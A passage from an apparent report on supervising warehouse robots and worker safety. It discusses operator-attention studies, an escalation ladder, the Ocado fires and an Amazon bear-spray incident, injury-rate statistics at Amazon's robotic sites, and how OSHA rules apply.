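In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It kept moving until late in the run, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected it. A timer that triggers when a robot stops moving would miss this kind of failure too. In a warehouse, a robot might similarly drive back and forth between two blocked aisles, so a progress trigger should measure movement toward the goal as well as speed.

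Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help explicitly, though the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving novices structured prompts and interrupting experts less. A warehouse could apply this by starting new operators on calls with a few fixed options and leaving open-ended problems to experienced staff.

The study is small, and an operator who can step in only once may behave differently from one who can try again. Its statistical tests appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which would make the differences between groups seem more certain than they are. The direction of the results is plausible, but a site should test its own operators before basing staffing rules on these findings.

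### Where operators look

Even an expert can't correct a failure that no one sees. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots. Each robot had three camera views, and the scenes showed a kitchen, a living room or a search along a hallway. Participants later replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained them.

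The study compared how often people looked over at a robot during each activity with that activity's share of the session. People looked more often than that share would predict when the robot made precise arm and gripper movements, and less often when it was driving or idle. People who watched the same scenario agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention, but people who watched different scenarios agreed much less.

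A fleet supervisor may miss a stuck robot, because it usually looks idle and people take little interest in idle robots. One participant reported getting bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something new. A wall of camera feeds is therefore a poor way to find stuck robots, and an alert is likely to work better.

Participants in the experiment did not have to find or fix faults, so the results cannot show how many faults people would miss. To keep participants engaged, the researchers asked them to talk to the robots while watching, which may have affected where they looked. Several participants doubted that their later explanations matched what they had been thinking at the time. An incident investigator who asks an operator why they were looking at a particular screen should expect the same uncertainty.

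### Giving instructions to the whole fleet

One way to reduce a supervisor's load is to have that person direct the fleet's work and leave the individual robots to software. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one operator can add a mission, cancel it, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. Software then forms teams, divides the tasks among them, and revises the plan as conditions change. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks.

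An operator who changes one priority may redirect dozens of robots, so the fan-out formula hardly applies to this kind of supervision. The limit is instead how well the operator understands the overall plan. The four requests would be useful after the bad map update in the earlier example, because the operator could cancel the stranded robots' urgent orders and reassign them to other robots.

Wang and colleagues designed the system for missions such as disaster relief and tested it in simulation, so it is unclear how much time it would save in a warehouse. A site that adopts such a system should count fleet instructions and individual rescues separately. Otherwise, it could report a ratio of 80 robots to one operator while leaving out a large team of people on the floor.

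### An escalation ladder

A call does little good if the person who receives it lacks the authority to act. An escalation ladder sets out who handles a problem at each level and who can end the response. The ladder below is based on the restart and lockout procedures for stopped robots, and a site would need to adapt it to its own jobs and local law.

| Step | Who may order it | Who may lift it |
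|---|---|---|
| Robot retries | The robot's software, up to a limit set by the site | The software, on success; any person may stop the attempts |
| Remote operator | The robot, the fleet software or anyone on site | The operator, once the robot is working again |
| Floor technician | The remote operator or the dispatcher | The technician, after leaving the danger area and removing any personal lock |
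| Zone stop | Anyone who sees a danger, or an automatic safety system | The shift supervisor, after floor staff confirm that the area is clear and the cause is under control |
| Site evacuation | Anyone, by raising the alarm, or an automatic detector | The site manager, after the fire service or other emergency responders agree |

Far more people are allowed to order a stop than to lift one, because an unnecessary zone stop wastes some working time, while a mistaken restart can kill someone. For the same reason, a remote operator should not be able to end a zone stop that a person on the floor ordered.

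Each of the lower steps also needs a time limit. Suppose a call goes to the dispatcher if no remote operator has answered within five minutes. With one operator and 60 robots, about a third of calls would reach that limit, and the dispatcher would spend much of the shift on problems that didn't need a technician. With two operators and 120 robots, about one call in eight would reach it. A time limit that works well when the desk is properly staffed can therefore overload the next step when the desk is short of people.

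Staff must also be free to skip steps. A person who sees smoke should raise the alarm and call the fire service immediately, without first asking a remote operator to look through a camera. Two fires at warehouses run by Ocado, a British online supermarket, show how important this can be.

### The fire at Andover

Ocado's robots at Andover, in the south of England, picked groceries from the top of two storage grids, each about 120 meters long, 80 meters wide and 6 meters high. The grids were not designed for people to enter. The main account of the fire there on February 5, 2019, is Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019). Its reviewers had access to the company's camera footage.

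| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | Electrical arcing starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers operate |
| Later, for five minutes | Staff turn the sprinklers off |
| About 02:45 | Staff, having turned the sprinklers back on, call the fire service |

An electrical fault in a battery charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The building's air-sampling fire detection system did not detect the fire as designed. After an engineer saw the flames, staff tried to deal with the fire themselves. Firefighters then worked for four days, but the building was a total loss. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that Ocado put the cost at £100 million.

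BBC News also mentioned an hour's delay in calling the fire service. For roughly the first half of that hour, nobody knew about the fire. The ladder could have shortened this period only through an automatic trigger, such as a heat sensor on the robot or its charger. The later steps depend on a person or a detector noticing something, and people had little reason to look at a robot charging in the middle of the night.

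In the second half hour, staff failed to escalate. They treated the fire as a job for the people on site, much like a jam that a technician could clear. Under the ladder, the engineer would have raised the alarm at 02:15 and a colleague would have called the fire service at once, 11 minutes before the sprinklers operated. Anyone trained to use an extinguisher could still have tried to put the fire out if it was safe.

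Staff also stood down too early, turning off the sprinklers before anyone had established that the fire was out. The camera footage showed that the fire grew significantly during those five minutes. Nobody on site should be able to shut off sprinklers during a fire without the fire service's agreement.

Whether the ladder would have saved the building is less clear. The fire was deep inside a densely packed grid, where firefighters could not reach it. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *PRESENTATION* (September 2019) concluded that, given the factors that had helped the fire grow, firefighters could not have prevented a total loss. That conclusion is about what they could do after the late call, and the fire service was partly judging its own work.

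The authority also had a policy interest in the sprinkler finding. The July report included a request that the authority's members reaffirm their support for sprinklers, and a system that failed because people switched it off is easier to defend than one that failed on its own. The timeline is still strong evidence because it is based on footage. But the fire had already burned for 45 minutes when the sprinklers came on, so nobody can say how much of the loss resulted from the five minutes without them.

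BBC News reported that Ocado later fitted extra smoke detectors close to the equipment, added heat sensors and removed the plastic lids from its robots. These measures address the charging fault and the slow detection. Settling who calls the fire service still requires a rule and regular drills, including on the night shift.

### The fire at Erith

On July 16, 2021, fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, southeast London. The company told Bateman (2021) that three robots had collided. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the brigade was called at 12:42 and about 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived. Nobody reported injuries. Around 100 firefighters attended, and the fire was under control by 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the call.

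Ocado said the fire at Erith damaged less than 1 percent of the grid, Retail Insight Network reported. This was a far better result than at Andover. The evidence doesn't yet show that a faster call was the reason, because the fire brigade gave the time of the call but not the time the fire started.

The Erith fire also started differently, and the call came in the middle of the day, when hundreds of people were in the building. The changes Ocado made after Andover may also have helped. The evacuation, at least, fits the ladder. Staff were already out when the fire brigade arrived, so crews did not have to start by getting 800 people to safety.

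A collision should also have its own trigger. Three crashed robots may look much like three robots in a traffic jam to the fleet management system, since all have stopped making progress. If the only trigger is a timer, the call joins the ordinary queue and may wait several minutes. An impact sensor or a sudden rise in battery temperature should stop the robots in the zone and send an urgent alert to someone who can see the grid. If that person finds smoke, or the camera view is blocked and a heat alarm continues, the next step is to evacuate.

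### The bear-repellent release in New Jersey

On December 5, 2018, a can of bear repellent discharged at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, releasing concentrated capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot. Twenty-four workers went to the hospital, one in critical condition, and medical staff treated about 30 more at the site.

Accounts differ on whether a robot caused this accident, though people often describe it that way. *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital* (Morris, 2018) reported on the day of the accident that the can had fallen off a shelf. *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) reported the next day the official explanation that an automated machine had punctured it.

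Amazon later gave a different account. Gizmodo's *After Bear Repellent Incident, Amazon Plans to Store Some Hazardous Products* reports the company's statement that the can came out of its packaging and may have discharged when it pressed against safety fencing. A robot carrying a pod could have pushed the can against the fence, but Amazon's account does not establish this. The account also comes from the company whose equipment and packing were in question.

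Insurance Journal's *Federal Agency Probing Accident That Sickened Amazon Workers in New Jersey* (2018) reported that OSHA had opened an investigation that could take up to six months. No published finding from it appears to settle the cause, so the robot's part remains unproven and we know only that a can discharged in a robotic warehouse.

The response is better documented. Eighty people left one part of the third floor shortly before 9 a.m., and emergency crews set up a treatment area outside. WPG Talk Radio's *Dozens Sickened by Bear Repellent at NJ Amazon Warehouse* reports that the rest of the building kept operating normally. This partial evacuation was a step between stopping a zone and emptying the site.

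Such a step can be reasonable when a hazard is confined to one area, but robot zones are the wrong basis for planning it. Their boundaries in the fleet management system only keep vehicles out, so an airborne irritant can spread past them. Emergency staff need to know how air moves through the building. If the inventory system lists the contents of each pod, it can attach a hazard warning to the call before a floor monitor goes in.

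Amazon said it had improved its technology for detecting health hazards and added manual checks when goods arrive and when workers put them into storage. It also planned specialized warehouses for its more hazardous products, with extra training for everyone who works there.

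## Reading injury records for harm from robots and from pace

Injury records can help show how often people get hurt in robotic warehouses if the reader separates two kinds of harm. A robot can strike or crush someone, and the pace that robots make possible can injure a picker's shoulder even if no robot comes near. A warehouse can reduce one kind of harm while the other gets worse.

### How the rates work

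The recordable injury rate is:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers a year. It equals the number of cases times 200,000, divided by the total hours worked. The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse with 50 cases over 2 million hours has a rate of 5.0.

An injury is generally recordable if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid, such as stitches, or keeps someone from their normal work. In a lost-time case, the worker misses at least one day after the day of the injury. In a light-duty case, the worker does restricted work or moves to another job. The remaining recordable cases need medical treatment but don't keep the worker from their normal work.

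The DART rate combines lost-time and light-duty cases. If the warehouse's 50 cases include 15 with lost time and 25 with light duty, its lost-time rate is 1.5 and its DART rate is 4.0. For the US warehousing sector in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage* gives a recordable rate of 4.5, a DART rate of 3.9 and a lost-time rate of 1.4.

Dividing by hours matters because many warehouse employees work part-time or for only part of the year. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver*, a May 2025 report from a group backed by labor unions, counts 39,062 recordable cases at Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites in 2024. Those sites had an average of about 820,000 employees, who together worked the hours of about 649,000 full-time workers. The rate is therefore 6.0 per 100 full-time workers, while dividing by the number of employees would give 4.8.

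### Injuries from contact with robots

Employers must report an injury to OSHA if it leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these "severe injury reports" for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet.

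That difference makes sense, since a low vehicle hits people low down and a robot arm can trap a hand. Sanders and colleagues recommend collision avoidance systems that can recognize individual extremities, because a foot may be in a robot's path while the rest of the person is not.

Deaths are rarer. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 in a national census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them and mobile robots in seven. In at least 24 cases someone was doing maintenance on the robot, and where the record described the job, it was usually unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. This is good support for strict procedures around stopped robots, even though 32 of the deaths were in manufacturing.

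Compensation claims include many more minor injuries. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims connected with robots. About 85 percent were medical-only, meaning the worker missed no more than seven days. The other 15 percent, the lost-time claims, accounted for 91 percent of the $8.3 million total cost, or about $48,000 each, compared with about $800 for a medical-only claim.

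Some of these people were hurt without being hit by a robot. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58 percent of the claims, and another 21 percent came from overexertion and similar strain, such as lifting robot parts or loading a machine repeatedly. Three-quarters of the claims were in manufacturing. In one claim that would be familiar in a warehouse, a worker reached under an AGV for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand.

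### Why the counts are too low

The three studies probably miss many injuries. A broken foot that a hospital treats without admitting the patient doesn't require a severe injury report. The reports also leave out most workplaces in states that run their own safety programs. Sanders and colleagues found about ten accidents a year, while Suresh and colleagues found an average of 54 claims a year in Ohio alone. The Ohio figure includes strains and minor injuries, but it gives some idea of how many injuries a search limited to severe ones misses.

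Cases involving robots are also hard to find in the records. There was no standard code for them, so Layne searched written descriptions for words such as "robot," "driverless" and "AGV," then read the matching cases. The list included "autonomous" but not "AMR," so the search could have missed descriptions that used only the abbreviation. It could also have missed cases because a clerk might have written that a "cart" hit someone. Searching for brand names wouldn't have helped, because the census removes them. Layne thinks the search may have undercounted the cases.

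The Ohio team searched with a wider set of terms. Three people reviewed each of the 2,399 possible cases, and the team kept fewer than half. But Ohio's state insurance system covers only about two-thirds of the state's workers. Employers that can show enough financial stability may insure themselves instead, and large companies with many robots are probably more likely to qualify.

Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio claims in 2020, before Amazon introduced Proteus, so neither can show how often the newest AMRs hurt people. Changes in record-keeping may also affect trends. The share of death records that mentioned maintenance rose from 42 percent before 2005 to 73 percent afterwards, but the later records were more detailed, which may explain some of the rise.

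### Why a count is not a risk

Even a complete count would not give the risk per robot. Layne's 83 percent does not show that stationary robots are more dangerous than mobile ones, because factories used far more robot arms than driverless vehicles for most of that period. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many robots of each kind were running, for how many hours, and how much time people spent near them.

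Suppose one warehouse has 100 robots and two contact injuries in a year, and another has 1,000 robots and five injuries. The second has more injuries but only a quarter as many per robot. Now suppose 200 people work full-time among the robots in the first warehouse, while the second keeps its robots behind a fence that only ten full-time floor monitors may cross. The first warehouse then has 1 injury per 100 exposed full-time workers, and the second has 50. A floor monitor should care about this rate, though a company choosing robots might care more about the rate per robot.

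The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Robots became more common in industry over that period, so the risk per robot probably fell, but a general decline in injuries or a change in how people filed claims could also have contributed to the drop. For now, these studies are much more useful for deciding which hazards to fix than which robot is safest.

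### Higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites

Most harm in a robotic warehouse probably doesn't involve contact with a robot. Amazon says strains and sprains account for more than half of its recordable injuries. The log entry for one may read "shoulder strain, picking," with no mention of the robot that brought the shelves. A keyword search for robots will miss that entry, so researchers compare injury rates at sites with and without robots.

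The best-known comparison came from *Reveal*, the publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, which obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. Engadget reported that between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries was 50 percent higher at the sites with robots than at those without. At one robotic center south of Seattle, the rate reached 22 per 100 workers in 2019. "Serious" injuries here are the DART cases, which include injuries to people who stayed at work on light duty.

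The Strategic Organizing Center reached a similar result for 2019. Anway, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, cites its figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, more than 54 percent above the rate at the others. Both results ultimately come from injury logs that Amazon itself kept, so they support each other less than independent sources would. *Reveal* also found that the serious-injury rate at a center in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Following one building avoids differences between sites, but the building may have changed in many other ways during those years.

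Pace is a plausible explanation. Anway cites a *New York Times* report that productivity targets rose from around 100 items an hour to between 300 and 400 at robotic sites. One worker had to place an item on a shelf every 11 seconds, or about 327 an hour. At 300 items an hour, a worker repeats that movement 3,000 times in a ten-hour shift instead of 1,000. The job involves much less walking but much more reaching and twisting.

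Amazon objected to *Reveal*'s use of "serious injury" and said the recovery time it grants workers had inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020). The objection has some merit, because an employer that gives a worker three days off for a sore wrist reports a more serious case than one that sends the same worker straight back to the line. But this would explain a gap between Amazon's own sites only if the robotic sites granted recovery time more readily.

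### Amazon's figures for 2022

By contrast, Amazon's chief technologist for robotics, Tye Brady, said that in 2022 the recordable rate was 15 percent lower at the company's robotics sites than at its other sites, and the lost-time rate was 18 percent lower. The company attributes this to robots that reduce walking, bending and lifting, and to newer workstations that keep items between mid-thigh and mid-chest, where they are easiest to handle.

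Different definitions cannot explain all of the conflict with *Reveal*. In 2022, about 95 percent of Amazon's recordable cases in the United States were DART cases, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's data. If the recordable rate really was 15 percent lower at robotic sites, the DART rate was almost certainly lower too.

Something else must have differed. Amazon may have made its robotic sites safer between 2019 and 2022, or the two comparisons may cover different buildings. A company with fulfillment centers, sorting centers and delivery stations can get very different results depending on which it counts as "non-robotics". Amazon published the two percentages without the underlying rates, the hours worked or a list of sites, so nobody outside the company can check which explanation is right. Critics' figures for 2022 don't help, because they compare Amazon with other companies,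 many of which also use robots. The Strategic Organizing Center put the serious-injury rate at Amazon's warehouses that year at 6.6 per 100 workers, more than double the rate elsewhere.

### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) separated the injuries by severity in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* and found that robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones. Their data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, which summarized the 2023 working paper.

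In this study, a severe injury is one that makes someone miss work, such as a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries are mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems that may put someone on light duty but don't make them miss work. Many of the injuries that *Reveal* called serious are therefore non-severe under this definition.

Burtch and colleagues compared robotic warehouses with traditional ones, then looked at busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. The increase in non-severe injuries at robotic sites was especially sharp during those periods. This is useful evidence about pace, because the workload goes up in a busy week while the robots and the building's layout stay much the same. It isn't conclusive, since busy weeks also bring overtime and inexperienced staff. The researchers attribute the rise "at least partially" to faster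 work.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than at the older centers. But they reported much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate at sites without robots, and some described burnout or "zoning out." People who post about their jobs are not a random sample of the workforce, and their posts are weaker evidence than measured pick rates. Still, the posts are consistent with the targets reported in the press, and workers who praise the robots have little obvious reason to invent a complaint about pace.

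In the comparison between sites, staff at traditional sites may handle heavier items, because goods that don't fit in a pod have to go through another kind of building. Some of the 40 percent reduction could therefore come from lighter lifting rather than from the robots. The direction of both results is believable, but a warehouse that installs robots would probably see somewhat different percentages.

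### How the mix of injuries changes the answer

Whether the total rises or falls depends on the mix of injuries before the robots arrive. The table applies the study's two percentages to three imaginary warehouses, each starting with 6 injuries per 100 workers.

| Severe before | Non-severe before | Severe after | Non-severe after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
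| 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The total stays the same when the drop in severe injuries equals the rise in non-severe ones:

0.40 × severe = 0.77 × non-severe

The total number of cases stays the same when severe cases make up about 66 percent of it (0.77 ÷ 1.17). The total falls if their share is higher and rises if it is lower.

Amazon was probably below it. In 2020, lost-time cases made up 40 percent of recordable cases at its US sites. Applied to that mix, the study's percentages would raise the total by about 30 percent and the DART rate by about 25 percent, half the gap that *Reveal* found. This is only a rough check, because the 40 percent covers robotic sites, traditional sites and delivery stations together.

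The mix of severe and non-severe injuries also depends on what managers do after an injury. A strained back is recorded as a light-duty case if the warehouse has a desk job free, and as a lost-time case if the worker has to stay home. Robotic sites may have had more light work to offer, which would reduce recorded severe injuries and increase non-severe ones even if workers were hurt just as badly. But in the first row of the table, this could account for at most 1.2 of the 2.3 additional non-severe injuries, because severe injuries fell by only 1.2.

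All the main claims can now go side by side.

| Source and period | Term used | Cases counted | Robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reveal*, 2016–2019 | Serious | Lost time and light duty | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center, 2019 | Serious | Lost time and light duty | 54% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues, 2016–2020 | Severe | Lost time | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues, 2016–2020 | Non-severe | Recordable without lost time | 77% higher |
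| Amazon, 2022 | Lost-time | Lost time | 18% lower |
| Amazon, 2022 | Recordable | All recordable cases | 15% lower |

The first five rows are compatible, because robotic sites could have had fewer injuries that sent people home and many more that put them on light duty. Only Amazon's figure for recordable injuries doesn't fit, and it is from a later year. The academic study is the best guide to what happened up to 2020. Determining whether robotic sites have since become safer overall would require data that Amazon has not released.

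### Amazon's injury rates up to 2025

Amazon's rates for all its sites, with and without robots, are easier to follow because employers send them to OSHA every year. The Strategic Organizing Center's figures for Amazon's US warehouse and delivery sites, per 100 full-time workers, are:

| Year | Lost time | Light duty | Other | All recordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
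| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The lost-time rate fell by more than half in four years, while the light-duty rate rose by about a third. The DART rate, which combines them, barely changed, from 5.9 to 5.7. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have become better at finding light work for injured people; either would produce the same rates. Light duty still matters, because Amazon's workers spent about 1.7 million days on restricted or transferred work in 2024, eight times as many as they spent away from work with injuries.

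Amazon reports further improvement in its 2025 data. At its US warehouses, the recordable rate fell by 16 percent in a year and by 39 percent over six years. The lost-time rate was flat for the year but 79 percent lower than six years earlier. In its courier operations, the recordable rate fell by 19 percent in a year and the lost-time rate by 28 percent. The company credits better equipment design, training and inspections, and says that robots such as Robin, Cardinal and Proteus spare people from heavy lifting and pushing. It doesn't separate the robots' contribution from that of the other measures.

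Amazon does best on lost-time injuries, which it calls "the most serious." In 2023, its warehouses had a lost-time rate of 1.1, compared with 1.4 at other companies' warehouses. Its critics emphasize light-duty injuries, on which it does worst. Its light-duty rate that year was 5.1, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, according to The Nation (2024). Amazon told the magazine that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors file their injuries under different codes.

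The dispute over benchmarks is just as important. In its report on 2024, Amazon compared itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, where the average recordable rate was 5.4, instead of with all warehouses, where it was 4.8. This compares large sites with other large sites, but the Strategic Organizing Center calculates that Amazon employed 79 percent of the people in that group, so the 5.4 average mostly reflects Amazon's own rate.

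The 2025 figures narrow the gap but do not close it. Amazon's warehouses had a recordable rate of 6.2 in 2024, and a 16 percent cut would bring it to about 5.2. The rate for the whole warehousing sector, including Amazon, was 4.5 in 2025. Amazon's lost-time rate is still lower than the sector's, at about 1.0 against 1.4. Amazon also said in 2021 that it would halve its overall injury rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center uses 2020 as the starting point, which makes the target 3.3. A fall of 16 to 19 percent from 6.0 would leave the rate at about 5.

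Amazon and its critics each measure progress on injuries from a year that suits their case. Amazon starts from 2019, while its critics start from 2020, when the company relaxed its production pressure to allow for pandemic precautions and injuries fell. Starting from that low point makes later progress look small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports that injuries and illnesses fell across US private industry in 2025 for the third year in a row, so some of the recent progress may also have nothing to do with Amazon.

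### What the Senate investigation adds

The fall in injuries in 2020 is evidence about pace. A US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders investigated Amazon for 18 months and published its findings in December 2024. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's summary, Amazon commissioned internal studies of the fall, and the team behind them recommended easing productivity pressure. Managers mostly rejected the advice because they did not want to slow production. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, such as how close together people worked, so the fall doesn't prove that pace was the cause. But Amazon's analysts, who had far better data than outsiders, took the possibility seriously.

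Data from busy weeks suggest the same thing. Amazon's sites recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day in 2024, about a third more than the week before. Injury counts normally rise somewhat when people work more hours, but the Senate committee also saw internal Amazon reports in which the injury rate peaked in busy weeks. During the 2021 Prime Day season, the company had filled only 71 percent of the jobs it needed to fill, which left more work for everyone else.

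Michigan Public's *Amazon manipulated injury data to make warehouses appear safer* (2024) reported that the committee also accused the company of manipulating its injury data to make its warehouses look safer. One concern was that Amazon did not refer some injured workers to outside doctors. An injury treated only with first aid at work may never become recordable, even if it is very painful. Amazon replied that the committee's report was "wrong on the facts" and relied on selective, outdated information.

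Whichever side of that dispute is right, the two practices would distort different rates. Keeping people away from doctors would lower the recordable rate. Putting injured people on light duty lowers the lost-time rate but doesn't change the DART rate. Anyone judging a warehouse should therefore ask for all three rates, the hours worked, and the number of visits to its first-aid room. A falling recordable rate is weaker evidence that safety is improving if first-aid visits are rising.

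### What a site should track

A single warehouse has too few injuries for anyone to learn much from its official rates alone. A site with 500 full-time workers and the sector's average lost-time rate would have about seven lost-time cases a year, but could easily have four one year and ten the next by chance alone. Contact injuries are rarer still. Even if the site goes a full year, or 1 million working hours, without one, its true rate could be as high as 0.6 per 100 workers, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Waiting for enough injuries to reveal a trend also leaves workers at risk in the meantime.

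Events that come before an injury are far more common, and a robotic warehouse already logs many of them.

| What to count | Divide by | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and contacts without injury | Hours people spend near moving robots | Routes, speeds or sight lines have become worse |
| Interventions on the floor | Robot operating hours | People are entering the robot area more often |
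| Reports of pain and minor strain, including first-aid cases | Hours worked at each type of station | The work is too fast or too repetitive |
| Items handled per person | Hours at the station | Strain may follow in the coming weeks |
| Lost-time and light-duty cases, with days of each | Total hours worked | Injuries are more frequent, more severe or slower to heal |

Interventions belong on the list because each trip to a stopped robot exposes someone to moving machines. Counting these trips also provides the exposure figure that the national studies lack. If gate logs show 20,000 entries to the robot floor in a year and staff report 40 near misses there, the site has one reported near miss for every 500 entries. Comparing this rate before and after a new rack or software update can show whether entries have become more dangerous or only more frequent. Remote interventions need a separate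 count because they expose nobody unless someone has to follow up in person.

The site should separate strain figures by task and by week. A warehouse-wide average can hide a problem among 60 pickers if everyone else has good results. If reports of sore wrists double at the picking stations two weeks after the hourly target goes up by a fifth, managers can lower the target or rotate people to other work without waiting for lost-time cases. They should also record when they change the light-duty policy, because a sudden drop in lost days may come from that change.

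A rise in near-miss reports can mean more danger, but it can also mean that people have started to trust the reporting system. If a manager's bonus depends on a low count, the count will soon fall, even if the danger doesn't. Automatic records, such as protective stops triggered by a person in the scanner's field, are harder to suppress, so they are a useful check on what people report. If robots keep stopping for people at one corner and nobody there has filed a near miss in months, someone should go and ask why.

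## Dealing with inspections and investigations

The US has no federal safety rule specifically for mobile robots. OSHA inspectors instead apply older rules on machines and trucks, along with a broad clause that covers serious hazards no rule addresses. The agency's largest set of warehouse cases, against Amazon, mainly concerned strained backs and shoulders, so employers still have little official guidance on how to supervise robots.

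### Rules an inspector can apply

The rule that applies depends on what went wrong. OSHA's machine-guarding rule requires employers to protect people from hazards such as rotating parts and places where a machine can pull in a hand. It suits a robot arm or conveyor better than a vehicle driving down an aisle. The lockout rule covers most servicing and unjamming.

OSHA's powered-truck rule covers forklifts and other industrial trucks with electric motors or engines. It forbids employers to let anyone stand or pass under the raised part of a truck, and it requires them to examine trucks at least daily. Those provisions make as much sense for a driverless forklift as for any other. But the rule also requires training for the truck's "operator," and it is unclear who that is when the truck drives itself with occasional help from someone in another state.

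Two other rules apply whether or not a vehicle has a driver. Employers must leave safe clearances in aisles where mechanical handling equipment operates, and they must keep exit routes clear. If a software fault leaves a line of robots in front of a fire exit, an inspector can cite the blocked exit without working out what the software did.

### What OSHA must prove under the general duty clause

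When no rule fits, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. *The OSH Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that Congress intended the clause as a catchall because OSHA could not write a standard for every kind of job.

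An OSHA letter by Fairfax (2003), *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*, lists four things that the agency must prove. Suppose a technician shortens the stop fields on a fleet of AMRs to get rid of nuisance stops, and pickers regularly cross the robots' route on foot. The evidence might look like this:

| What OSHA must prove | Possible evidence | What the employer might argue |
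|---|---|---|
| The employer exposed its workers to a hazard | Camera footage of pickers crossing the route | Only trained floor monitors may go there |
| The hazard was recognized | The maker's manual, an industry standard or the site's own near-miss reports | Nobody in the industry considered this a hazard |
| It was likely to cause death or serious physical harm | The robots' weight and speed, and injuries elsewhere | The robots move too slowly to do more than bruise someone |
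| A feasible and useful fix existed | The original stop-field settings | The longer fields would keep the robots from working at all |

According to Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*, OSHA cites hazards rather than particular incidents, so it doesn't have to wait for an injury, and it can use industry standards to show that a hazard was recognized and that a fix was feasible. This gives the voluntary standards for mobile robots some legal weight even at a site where no contract requires them.

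OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* also requires the inspector to document that workers were exposed to the hazard within the previous six months. If the technician restored the stop fields a year ago, OSHA can no longer cite the employer for the old settings.

These requirements help explain why the clause accounts for so few of OSHA's citations, as Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* notes. But OSHA does apply it to moving vehicles. In August 2026, OSHA answered a question about trash collectors, who have no standard of their own. It said the clause requires employers to protect them from recognized hazards such as being struck by a vehicle, and it cited NIOSH and ANSI guidance on reflective clothing. An inspector could reason the same way about a person walking among robots.

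In July 2025, OSHA proposed limiting how the General Duty Clause applies to "inherently risky" professional activities. It named sectors such as live entertainment, animal handling and motorsports, so the proposal would probably make little difference to warehouses.

### The Amazon inspections of 2022

The largest investigation of Amazon's warehouses began with referrals from federal prosecutors in New York. On July 18, 2022, OSHA opened inspections in Deltona, Florida; Waukegan, Illinois; and New Windsor, New York, according to the US Department of Labor. OSHA opened three more on August 1, in Colorado, Idaho and upstate New York.

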